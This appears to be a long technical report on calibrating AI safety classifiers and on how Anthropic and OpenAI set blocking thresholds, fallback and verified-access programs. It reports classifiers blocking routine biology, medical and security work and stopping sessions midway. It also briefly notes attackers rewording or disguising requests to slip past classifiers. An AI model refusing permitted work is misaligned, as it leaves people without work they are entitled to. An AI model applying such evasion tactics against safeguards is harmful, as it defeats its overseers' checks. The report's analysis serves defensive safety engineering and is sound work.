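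Because ECE weights each bin by its size, a small field barely affects it. If firmware requests make up 1% of traffic and the classifier labels them with 95% confidence but 35% accuracy, that 60-point gap adds at most 0.6 points to the overall ECE, and less if opposite errors in the same bin partly cancel it. A classifier with an overall ECE of 2% could therefore mislabel about two thirds of firmware requests. To detect this, the developer has to measure calibration on requests from that field alone.

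ECE also doesn't measure whether a classifier can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a classifier that labels everything safe with 99.9% confidence has an ECE of zero but misses every harmful request. Afrin and Shihab (2026) therefore treat ECE as a secondary measure in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. One of their main measures is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the classifier's score and the outcome (1 or 0).

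### What tests of guard models have found

In October 2024, Liu and colleagues published a test of nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks. Most of the models were overconfident, and several gave over half of their labels with more than 90% confidence. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, 14.4%, but its error ranged from 4.4% on one benchmark to 33.8% on another. These models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

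WildGuard's result on prompts written to get around safeguards does not fit the general finding of overconfidence. Its F1 was 92.8% and its ECE was 34.9%. An F1 that high means at most about 13% of its labels were wrong, and overconfidence cannot add more to the ECE than the share of wrong labels. Either WildGuard was badly underconfident on many of these prompts or one of the two figures is a mistake.

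Newer guard models are not always better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* introduces LLaDA-Guard, which estimates how likely a request's text would be if it were safe and if it were unsafe, then compares the two. The table gives average results on seven general safety benchmarks and the ECE on one of them, a set of harmless but alarmingly worded prompts, such as how to kill a mosquito. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes especially heavily, and lower values are better.

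| Guard model | Average ECE | Average log loss | ECE on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8% | 0.33 | 15.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 0.47 | 7.5% |
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 0.48 | 23.8% |
| NemoGuard | 12.6% | 0.50 | 30.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.7% | 1.69 | 7.0% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 13.8% | 0.48 | 23.5% |

Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, both in the 2024 test, have a lower average expected calibration error (ECE) than the newer Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard. NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have nearly the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's log loss is more than three times as high, which suggests that it made some mistakes with extreme confidence. Such mistakes can escape the second check in a two-stage system. LLaDA-Guard gave relatively few wrong labels with more than 90% confidence, while Qwen3Guard gave many more.

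LLaDA-Guard has the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), but both Llama Guard models have lower ECE on the harmless prompts, which are closer to a specialist's problem. The paper attributes LLaDA-Guard's calibration to its scoring method. However, its comparison of that method with ordinary label prediction, using the same model weights, reports only classification results, so the cause of the better calibration remains uncertain.

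Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which can make their scores almost useless for setting a threshold. Na (2026) found in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* that 99.8% of one such model's scores were at zero or one. When false positives were limited to 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall. The scores are likely so extreme because the reasoning settles the verdict before the model produces the label. Sampling the reasoning several times and averaging the scores would probably not help much, since new reasoning changed only 2.5% of the verdicts on text. Na's own guard model, which gives a score without writing reasoning, had an ECE of 4.3%.

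Scores can also rank verdicts usefully even when they are poorly calibrated as probabilities. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained separate models to predict whether a guard model's verdict was right. They used 13 safety and security datasets, each time training on 12 and testing on the one left out. The best predictor had an AUC of 0.78, so it usually scored a correct verdict above a wrong one, but even the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) was 20.6%. The weakest pairing of predictor and guard model had an AUC of 0.55, so its ranking was barely better than guessing. These results are for the predictors' probabilities, not the guard models' own scores.

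Faulkner and colleagues also tried keeping only the verdicts with the highest confidence scores. Using the best predictor for each guard model, they could keep between 24% and 36% of the verdicts with at most 10% of those kept being wrong. But they needed the test labels to find that cutoff, so a team with no labels from its own field couldn't set it. In a new field, confidence scores like these are more useful for deciding which requests an expert should read first than for estimating how many verdicts are wrong.

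A confidence cutoff chosen on one kind of data can fail on another. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) chose a cutoff that let their guard model decide at least 80% of development cases by itself, with the rest sent for review. They then tested it on agent logs in an unfamiliar layout and on cases that came with their own policy. Without special calibration training, the model decided only 34% to 42% of these cases by itself, so about three fifths would have gone to review instead of the expected fifth.

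In the calibration training, Pham and colleagues showed the guard model the same safety case in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent log, and penalized confidence that was out of line with its performance on the other formats. The trained model decided between 73% and 78% of the cases. The extra cases were harder, so its F1 on the agent logs it decided was lower, at 75.0% compared with 87.5% for the version that passed most cases on.

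None of these five studies tested a specialist technical field. The closest is a *CorrectGuard* dataset of malicious instructions hidden in code, which a reader can often spot without understanding the program. Pham and colleagues say they do not claim that their results extend to new safety domains. The studies give good reason to expect poor calibration on firmware or laboratory protocols, but they do not estimate how poor it would be.

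### What fifty labels can show

Suppose a firmware team sorts 50 labeled requests by confidence score into ten bins of five. If the classifier's true accuracy in a bin is 50%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 5), or about 22 percentage points, so the team could easily measure 20% or 80%.

These random gaps do not cancel, because ECE averages their absolute sizes. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier with confidence spread evenly between 50% and 100% would show an average ECE of about 14% in this test, so measuring 14% on 50 requests is not evidence of a problem. WildGuard's average ECE in 2024 was almost the same, but most of the benchmarks behind that figure were much larger.

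A team with 50 labelled examples can use a simulation to check whether its classifier's confidence scores are well calibrated. The team keeps the 50 scores and randomly marks each label right or wrong, using the score as the probability that the label is right. It then calculates the expected calibration error (ECE). Repeating this 1,000 times gives the range of ECEs to expect from a well-calibrated classifier. If the real ECE is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, the scores are probably miscalibrated.

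Using fewer bins reduces the noise. With two bins of 25 examples each, the same perfectly calibrated classifier would show an ECE of about 6%. In a field with many false positives, a natural choice is one bin for flagged requests and one for allowed requests, because a classifier can be badly overconfident about the requests it flags while being accurate about those it allows.

With a single bin, expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. If the classifier's average confidence is 95% and it gets 18 of 50 requests right, the Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 24% to 50%. The whole interval is far below 95%, so fifty labels are enough to detect a failure of that size.

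A large gap between a classifier's average score and the overall rate of positive cases shows that it is miscalibrated, but a small gap is much weaker evidence that it is well calibrated. Afrin and Shihab prove that the true calibration error is at least as large as this gap, but it can be far larger. In their example, half the cases score 0.25 and half score 0.75. If 75% of the first group and 25% of the second are positive, the average score matches the overall rate of 50%, yet every score is off by 50 percentage points.

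### Correcting scores with little data

Temperature scaling adjusts every score with a single number, T, so it needs few labels. It divides the score's log-odds by T and converts the result back into a score:

log-odds(new score) = log-odds(s) / T, where log-odds(s) = log(s / (1 − s))

In temperature scaling, the developer picks the temperature, T, that makes the classifier's scores best fit the labelled examples. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.05 becomes 0.19. Temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of Na's guard model from 4.3% to 1.5%.

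Temperature scaling has two limits that matter in a specialist field. It doesn't change how the classifier ranks requests, so it can't help separate harmless requests from harmful ones. It also can't move a score across 0.5. If the classifier is right about only 35% of firmware requests, temperature scaling can lower its confidence toward 50% but no further, which leaves a gap of at least 15 points. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the log-odds, so it can move scores across 0.5, but it has two numbers to fit instead of one.

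A temperature fitted on one kind of data may not suit another. Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on XSTest, the set of harmless and harmful everyday questions, and applied it to the other benchmarks. The table shows the ECE before and after this correction and two others. HarmBench contains harmful prompts, and OpenAI Moderation contains mixed content.

| Guard model and benchmark | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
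|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, XSTest | 20.5% | 9.4% | 23.9% | 21.0% |
| Llama Guard, HarmBench | 68.1% | 66.7% | 65.1% | 67.9% |
| WildGuard, HarmBench | 6.3% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 30.6% |
| WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation | 33.8% | 32.4% | 58.7% | 33.6% |
| WildGuard, average of seven | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 21.3% |

For Llama Guard, the temperature halved the error on the data used to fit it but barely changed it on HarmBench. In the test by Pham and colleagues, a temperature fitted on development data lowered the ECE on unfamiliar formats from 25–38% to 12–22%, which is still too high to treat the scores as probabilities.

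Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. The tester gives the guard model an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats the resulting score as the model's built-in bias. The tester then divides each label's probability by its probability on the empty input and rescales the two results so they add up to 1.

Contextual calibration can change WildGuard's scores drastically. The model rates a blank prompt 99.5% likely to be safe, so the correction pushes the scores for all other prompts toward "unsafe". A request originally rated 95% likely to be safe becomes 91% likely to be unsafe. This explains why the correction removed nearly all of WildGuard's error on HarmBench, where everything is harmful, but made the error much worse on OpenAI Moderation. Most of the guard models that Liu and colleagues tested also lean toward "safe" on a blank prompt, so the correction would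 probably add false positives in a field that already has too many.

Batch calibration estimates a classifier's bias toward one label from a batch of real, unlabeled requests. It works poorly when nearly all the requests belong to one class, because it treats the imbalance as bias. This is why it raised WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) from 6.3% to 30.6% on HarmBench, where nearly all the requests are harmful. Firmware traffic would be mostly harmless, so the correction would make the classifier more likely to flag harmless requests.

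A few labels from the field are more useful than either method. Afrin and Shihab tested corrections to the confidence scores of language models that judge whether answers are correct, in eight areas including mathematics, code and reading comprehension. They compared a temperature fitted on 16 labels from the new area with corrections fitted in other areas. They measured the change in the Brier score, where a negative change is an improvement.

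| Correction | Fitted on | Average change in Brier score | Cases made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 16 labels from the new area | −0.171 | 9% |
| Temperature scaling | The seven other areas together | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | One other area | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | 16 labels from the new area | −0.136 | 12% |
| Platt scaling | One other area | −0.052 | 34% |

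Sixteen labels from the right area did slightly better than labels from all the other areas together, but the margins of error overlap widely. The study showed more clearly that the one-number correction was safer than the two-number correction, especially when the labels came from other areas. Even the best method left an average expected calibration error (ECE) of about 25%, though part of that is noise from test sets of only 24 answers. The study did not include safety classifiers, and most of the judges were small models.

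### Borrowing from related fields

A developer doesn't have to choose between a field's own labels and everyone else's. Partial pooling combines them and gives the field's own labels more weight as their number grows. For an accuracy estimate, the weight on the field's own result is

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

where τ is how much true accuracy typically varies between related fields, σ² is the variance of a single result and n is the number of labels.

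Suppose a classifier is right about 10 of 20 firmware requests, and its accuracy in related fields, such as device drivers and operating systems, averages 80% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance between fields, τ², is then 0.01, and the sampling variance of the firmware result, σ²/n, is 0.25/20, or 0.0125. The firmware result therefore gets a weight w of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0125), or about 0.44, and the combined estimate is 0.44 × 50% + 0.56 × 80%, or about 67%. If the classifier were right about 100 of 200 requests instead, w would rise to 0.89 and the estimate would fall to 53%.

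Partial pooling also works for temperatures. It gives each field its own T but pulls the values for small fields toward the average. Nobody appears to have tested it on safety classifiers. The closest evidence is Afrin and Shihab's result for the seven other areas together, which used one shared temperature and so ignored differences between areas.

Partial pooling can hide the failures that matter most here. If the classifier does worse on firmware than on related fields, the combined result makes it look better on firmware than it is. The developer should choose the related fields before looking at the results and report the field's raw result beside the combined one. With only two or three related fields, the estimate of τ is little more than a guess, so it makes sense to try several values.

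### When harmful requests are rare

Even a well-calibrated score can mislead if the base rate of harmful requests changes. Developers often train and test classifiers on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, while real traffic contains very few harmful requests. LLaDA-Guard, for example, computes its score as if harmful and harmless requests were equally common.

On balanced data, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a request is harmful. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, the odds before scoring are 1 to 999. Multiplying the two gives 9 to 999, which is a probability of about 0.9%. The score would have to reach 0.999 before the request was as likely to be harmful as not.

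*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives this correction as a shift in the log-odds. For a classifier trained on balanced data, the formula is

log-odds(corrected) = log-odds(score) + log(π / (1 − π))

where π is the new base rate. The correction moves all the scores by the same amount, so it doesn't change their order or improve the classifier. It does stop a developer from reading 0.9 as near certainty, which matters when someone weighs the cost of a needless block against the cost of a miss.

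The calculation assumes that only the proportion of harmful requests has changed, and that harmless requests in the new field look like those in the training data. This assumption is often false in specialist fields. If half of all harmless firmware requests score above 0.9, a score of 0.9 is hardly evidence of harm, and the true probability of harm is even lower than 0.9%.

Afrin and Shihab tested a version of the correction that estimates the new base rate from unlabeled scores. It helped in simulations where only the base rate changed. When they tested it on shifts between real subject areas, it was the only method that made the average Brier score worse, and it did so in 49% of cases. In a specialist field, the developer should set the base rate from a random sample of labeled traffic or try a range of plausible values, rather than infer it from the scores.

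### Thresholds with a guaranteed limit

A developer who mainly wants to limit false positives can skip probabilities and use a conformal threshold, which depends only on the order of the scores. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, applied the method to email filters. The developer collects n harmless requests that played no part in training and scores them. For each new request, the developer then calculates

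p = (1 + number of harmless examples that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

and flags the request if p is at or below the chosen limit. For a limit of 1%, p must be 0.01 or less. The smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so the classifier can't flag anything until the developer has 99 harmless examples. With exactly 99, it flags only requests that score above all of them. A limit of 0.1% needs at least 999 examples.

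The guarantee is that the chance of flagging a new harmless request is at most 1%, on average over the sets of examples the developer might have collected. The threshold from any one set can still have a higher false-positive rate. With 99 examples and no tied scores, the chance of this is 37% (0.99⁹⁹), and the true rate will fall between about 0.03% and 3.7% in 95% of cases. With 999 examples, that range narrows to about 0.5% to 1.7%.

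*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a stricter method, the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, which also picks the threshold from ranked scores but keeps the error rate within the limit with high probability. To be 95% sure that the rate is at most 1%, the developer needs 299 harmless examples and a threshold above all their scores. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) uses a related approach, choosing the lowest threshold at which a cautious upper bound on the error rate stays within the limit.

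Neither method prevents recall from falling. Bista and colleagues first chose thresholds for three email classifiers in the usual way, on a validation set. They then set a 1% limit using 2,000 harmless emails.

| Classifier | Usual threshold: false positives | Usual threshold: recall | Conformal threshold: false positives | Conformal threshold: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the task | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
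| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

GPT-4o lost so much recall because it used only ten different scores. One possible cutoff flagged 1.5% of harmless emails and the next flagged 0.1%, so only the stricter cutoff met the 1% limit. Temperature scaling couldn't help because it doesn't separate emails with the same score. When the researchers sampled GPT-4o's answers with some randomness and averaged three scores per email, recall was 73.2% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. A developer should count the distinct scores a classifier produces before promising a strict false-positive limit.

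The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which here means that the harmless examples and the new harmless requests could have come in any order from the same source. Examples from general traffic don't meet that condition for firmware. Bista and colleagues saw the guarantee fail even between two collections of ordinary email. When they set BERT's threshold on one and tested it on the other, the false-positive rate was 2.1%, about twice the limit.

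The labelled examples have to come from the field itself and should be as varied as its real traffic. If the threshold is set above the highest of 99 scores, one harmful request mislabelled as harmless can raise it enough to let most real attacks through. An expert should reread the highest-scoring examples before anyone uses the threshold, but should not drop a request just because its score is inconvenient.

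Bista and colleagues recommend collecting at least 1,000 harmless examples and having people review every case until the developer has that many. Few specialist fields can supply them quickly. A developer with 99 harmless examples can set a provisional threshold and make the estimate more precise as experts label more traffic. After any change to the model or its instructions, the developer has to score a fresh set of harmless examples and choose the threshold again.

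## Deciding what to block and what happens to blocked requests

A conformal threshold keeps false positives below a limit, but the developer still has to choose the limit. That means deciding how many harmless requests it is worth blocking to stop one harmful request, which depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

### The cost rule

Suppose a request has probability p of being harmful. If the classifier flags it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp, where C_fp is the cost of a false positive. If the classifier lets it through, the expected cost is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when

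p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_fp

which rearranges to

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_miss)

If missing a harmful request is as bad as flagging a harmless one, the classifier should flag only requests that are more likely harmful than not. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false positive, the classifier should flag any request with a probability of harm above 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. At that ratio, it is worth blocking 5,000 harmless requests to stop one harmful one.

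The rule applies to the probability that a request is harmful, so the developer has to adjust the classifier's raw score for the base rate. Suppose a well-calibrated classifier was trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and the rule is to flag any request with more than a 0.01% probability of being harmful. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a raw score of 0.5 corresponds to that probability, so the cutoff is 0.5. If only one in a million is harmful, the cutoff rises to about 0.99, although the costs haven't changed. A field with few attackers should therefore have a higher cutoff, and firmware may well be such a field. But attackers who learned of the higher cutoff could disguise their requests as firmware work.

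### False positives per catch

If 10 of 100,000 requests are harmful, a classifier with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate catches 9.5 of them on average. It also flags about 5,000 harmless requests, or about 526 for each harmful one it catches.

If a miss does as much harm as 10,000 false positives, the classifier is well worth using. Letting everything through would do as much harm as 100,000 false positives, and blocking everything would do almost exactly the same amount. Using the classifier does as much harm as about 10,000 false positives, half from the false positives themselves and half from the harmful requests it still misses. But if a miss is only 100 times as harmful as a false positive, using the classifier does as much harm as about 5,050 false positives, compared with 1,000 for letting everything through. The company would then do better to raise the threshold or switch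 the classifier off.

The break-even point is the number of false positives per catch, and it varies widely with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests caught | False positives per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 9.5 | 526 |
| 1 harmful request instead of 10 | 5,000 | 0.95 | 5,263 |
| 100 harmful requests instead of 10 | 4,995 | 95 | 53 |
| False-positive rate of 0.5% | 500 | 9.5 | 53 |
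| False-positive rate of 50% | 49,995 | 9.5 | 5,263 |

These averages can justify having a classifier but not a particular threshold. Suppose a lower threshold would raise recall from 95% to 96% and the false-positive rate from 5% to 10%. The change would add 5,000 false positives and catch 0.1 more harmful requests, or 50,000 false positives for each extra harmful request caught. If missing a harmful request is as bad as 10,000 false positives, the change isn't worth making, even though the new threshold averages only about 1,040 false positives per harmful request caught.

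### Which inputs are guesses

A developer can measure the false-positive rate with a few hundred expert labels. The other inputs are much less certain, especially how much harm a miss would cause.

Suppose a false positive wastes $10 of a specialist's time. If one miss in a million led to a disaster costing $1 trillion, the average miss would cost $1 million and the threshold for blocking would be 0.001%. If the rate were one in a billion, the average miss would cost $1,000 and the threshold would be about 1%. The threshold therefore changes a thousandfold depending on a probability that nobody can measure directly.

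Companies rely partly on judgment for this input. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of how Anthropic assessed chemical and biological risk in one of its restricted models, objects that the assessment rests largely on subjective evidence. It adds that Anthropic has disclosed no independent evaluation of that risk, although the company gave outside groups a near-final model to test for other dangers. Outsiders have little basis for checking Anthropic's estimate, though this doesn't show that the estimate is too high or too low.

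The base rate is also uncertain, because a company seldom learns about the harmful requests that its classifier missed. Recall is usually measured on test prompts, but real attackers can reword a blocked request and try again. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 20 wordings would succeed at least once 64% of the time. But one answer is rarely enough to build a weapon, and repeated flags can get an account suspended.

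Even a good estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false positive would be hard to apply literally. By the 3/n rule, showing that less than 0.01% of a group of requests is harmful takes about 30,000 labeled requests, all of them harmless. A developer can instead work out the ratio that a threshold implies and state it, which would at least let others dispute it. A company that chose the 10% false-positive rate in the example above would be treating a miss as at least 50,000 times as bad as a false positive.

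### Anthropic's decision in June 2026

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its classifiers blocked almost all biology requests, and the company expected many false positives. Its tests had shown that the model could beat experts on some highly complex biology tasks. Anthropic explained the choice by comparing possible harms, concluding that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find elsewhere, with potentially catastrophic results.

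Anthropic also argued that a request's content often doesn't reveal its purpose. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A skilled attacker can present dangerous work as research of that kind. Anthropic cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs.

The other reason was speed. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. It decided on biologists' behalf to accept more blocks of their requests so that programmers, writers and other users could have the model sooner.

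A safety margin makes sense when a miss does far more harm than a false positive. It flags even requests that are very likely harmless, because missing the few harmful ones would do more harm than flagging the rest. At launch, the biology margin included requests that were almost certainly harmless. Anthropic says the cybersecurity margin also let through only requests that looked very clearly safe.

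The case for the broad block depends on the alternative to which it is compared. Biologists lost little compared with a delay, since they would not have had Fable 5 either way and could still use an Opus model. But they lost a great deal compared with a launch under a narrower classifier, in exchange for a reduction in risk that Anthropic did not quantify.

The argument from speed also weakens with time, and the August rewrite came about two months after launch. The possible catastrophe is now almost the only justification for blocking the dual-use biology that Fable 5 still blocks.

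The launch drew immediate complaints. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the blocks had become a running joke by August.

### Objections and replies

Critics can object that the cost rule adds up false positives regardless of who is affected. If 5,000 false positives are spread across 5,000 people, most will barely notice, but if they all fall on 50 laboratories, each loses 100 answers and may have to stop using the model. Anthropic's average of fewer than 5% of sessions could be consistent with either situation.

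The usual reply is that the danger is concentrated too. Blocking questions on harmless subjects would spread the burden more evenly, but it wouldn't prevent any weapons. This is a good argument for strict limits in virology, where an attacker might need help, but a much weaker one for rare-disease diagnosis or radiation dosing, where a classifier also blocked routine work. A developer could treat the tenth block on the same person in a week as more harmful than the first. But repeated flags can also be a sign of an attacker, so the developer would need other evidence of who the person is.

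Defenders also object that models have often refused routine work in the student defense competition, while an attacker who gets refused can turn to another model. If the other model helps equally well, the block prevents almost no harm but hinders defenders just as much.

Anthropic accepts much of this argument. It aims to let Fable 5 find vulnerabilities that many other models can find, and it agrees with the security community that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. But it argues that some help is not available elsewhere, so blocking requests about the most complex vulnerabilities can deny attackers the capability until other models catch up. The block also stops defenders from using that time to find and fix the flaws, unless they have another way to get access. In practice, Anthropic is stricter than its principles suggest, because it still blocks many requests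 that it considers low-risk.

For automated work, the number of steps matters more than the false positive rate for a single request. If an agent's job has 200 steps and each has a 0.1% chance of a false positive, the job has an 18% chance of at least one. At 1% per step, the chance is 87%. These figures assume that errors are independent. In practice they cluster by subject, so some jobs would nearly always stop and others almost never would. Constantin reports that some users' Fable 5 sessions stopped partway through a task. After such a block, the user may have to repeat earlier work.

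Fallback partly answers this objection because the job continues, but a weaker model then does some of the work. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends that researchers record the exact model, the time and every fallback, and repeat any analysis that has important consequences. A laboratory that doesn't keep these records could publish a result without knowing that two models produced it.

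### How the remedy changes the cost

A hard block leaves a harmless user with no answer, whereas with fallback to another model the user loses only the difference in quality between the two models' answers. Fable 5's fallback at launch was Opus 4.8, according to HLTH (2026), a health-technology outlet. Anthropic later switched to Opus 5. On the GPQA science questions discussed earlier, fallback to Opus 4.8 recovered most of the performance that a hard block would have lost.

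More false positives can be acceptable when flagged requests get a milder response than a hard block. If fallback is a tenth as bad for a harmless user as a hard block, C_fp falls tenfold, and the threshold in the main example falls from 0.01% to 0.001%. The classifier should then flag requests it would otherwise have let through. This may be partly why Anthropic was willing to start with such a broad biology classifier.

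However, fallback also gives harmful users an answer. If C_weak is the expected harm from the weaker model's answer, the rule becomes

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_miss − C_weak)

If the weaker model's answer has half the expected harm of the stronger model's, the threshold doubles to about 0.002%. If the expected harm is the same, flagging achieves nothing. Falling back to the weaker model therefore makes sense only for capabilities on which the two models differ, and these are often why a specialist wanted the stronger model.

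The developer can also defer the decision to a stronger model or a person. Let R be the cost of a review, and assume the reviewer is always right. A review costs less than letting the request through when R < p × C_miss, and less than blocking it when R < (1 − p) × C_fp. Suppose a review costs a tenth as much as a false positive, and a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a false positive. The developer should then send every request whose probability of being harmful is between 0.001% and 90% for review, and block requests above 90% without review.

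People can rarely do this review while the user waits. Reviewing the 5,010 flags in the main example would take about 250 hours at three minutes each, and a researcher who gets an answer the next day is only slightly better off than one who was blocked. If a stronger model first cleared 90% of the harmless flags, people would have about 25 hours of review left. If that model also wrongly cleared 2% of the harmful requests the classifier had caught, recall would fall from 95% to about 93%.

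Verified access lowers the probability that a request is harmful but doesn't change the consequences of an error. Suppose one request in 10,000 from the public is harmful, but only one in a million from verified users. The same question about an exploit is then about 100 times less likely to be harmful when a verified user asks it, so the classifier can use a higher threshold for blocking. An attacker who steals a verified account also faces the higher threshold, so these programs impose strict security requirements.

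### Access for life scientists

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved users access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions on biology. Mythos is Anthropic's most capable line of models for cybersecurity and biology, and Fable is the version with stricter safeguards for general use. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced in August that the first participants had enrolled and that Anthropic was developing the program with the US government. Other researchers in biology and chemistry could use only Opus-class models for professional work.

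IntuitionLabs described the program as invite-only when Fable 5.1 came out in September. A scientist without an invitation therefore had no obvious way to get full access, even for harmless work.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. OpenAI limits its own program to selected institutions that have service agreements with it, and it considers their biosafety and security controls. This excludes independent biologists and small laboratories without an agreement. Neither company appears to have published how many scientists have access through these programs, how many it has turned down or how long applicants wait.

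### Access for security professionals

The routes for security work are more open. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program from one level of access to three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets a target of seven business days for a decision or a request for more information. Access to Mythos on outside cloud services takes about five more business days. Both figures are company targets, not measured waiting times.

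OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* described it as a way to base access on identity and trust. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported plans to expand it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. OpenAI now runs it as Daybreak, with levels called Blue and Red.

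| Level | Who can apply | What opens up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations, and individuals on a paid plan | Fewer classifier blocks on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations | The same models, with a higher level of access |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations that pass an in-depth review involving the US government | The same models, with the highest level of access |
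| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved companies | Fewer refusals on stronger models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |

An individual approved for Daybreak Blue still gets the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model. Even companies with Red access need separate approval from OpenAI for GPT-6 Cyber. By contrast, an individual approved under Anthropic's program can use Mythos 5.1.

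Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key to join Daybreak, and the program is not available in every region. Anthropic is cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It also considers whether a government could force an organization to hand over its access.

Both programs restrict work for customers. A company approved for Anthropic's program has to apply again before using it to test customers' systems, and Anthropic isn't yet accepting products that customers use themselves. OpenAI doesn't allow companies to extend Daybreak access to customers and directs them to a separate partner program. A firm that maintains industrial controllers for many small factories could therefore find it harder to get access than a large manufacturer checking its own devices.

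Privacy rules can also limit access. By default, Anthropic requires human review of automated safety flags, but Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not yet support this review. Bedrock customers can therefore join only if they have a special exemption from Anthropic's data retention rules.

The public figures for these programs are mostly plans or totals from a single date. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that about 200 organizations had Mythos access in June, before the program had its current levels. Neither that figure nor OpenAI's plan for thousands of users shows how many specialists applied or were rejected.

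OpenAI warns that its systems may still block, slow or reroute requests from verified users, and that the model itself may still refuse them. Users also have to switch Daybreak on, so a tester who forgets will measure the standard safeguards. OpenAI once removed access from some individual accounts because of its own error in the verification process, and those users had to apply again with no guarantee of approval.

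Verification helps most when the rules block someone's legitimate work, such as penetration testing. It helps much less when a classifier flags someone by mistake. The medical physicists whose radiation calculations triggered a cyber classifier have no security work to describe on an application. A compiler developer might qualify by presenting fuzzing as defensive testing, but would be asking for access to dangerous capabilities to fix an ordinary crash.

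The programs can also make a developer slower to correct such mistakes. Anthropic classes reverse engineering malware as benign in its list for Fable 5, yet on its October page it names malware analysis as work the classifiers may interrupt and tells affected professionals to apply. Applying may be reasonable for a security company, but a better classifier would be far more useful to an engineer who examines one suspicious file a year.

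### The release pause of November 2026

Anthropic chose a broad block over a delay in June, but by November it had chosen a delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as writing that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Anthropic had found that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard it thought more capable models required.

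Johnson's article conflates this pause in general release with a six-week delay that Amodei announced in the same essay. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, specifies that the six-week delay applies to training the next model. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reports the pause in general release. In the passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei gives no end date for the pause and no target for false positives or misses.

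The cost rule suggests one reason for the change. As a model becomes more capable, a miss can do more harm, so the threshold falls and the classifier flags more harmless work. At some point, blocking so much of the new model's use is worse than making everyone wait for it. A wider margin also may not stop attackers who write prompts to get around the classifier. If those attackers were the problem, Anthropic would need better recall rather than a broader rule. Amodei didn't say in the statement which problem the company found.

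The pause applies to general release, so verified access has become more important. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the newest Mythos model as available to vetted organizations through the verification programs. Specialists outside those organizations have to wait. Whether the wait helps them depends on how Anthropic improves the classifiers, because a company can reduce misses by flagging more harmless requests.
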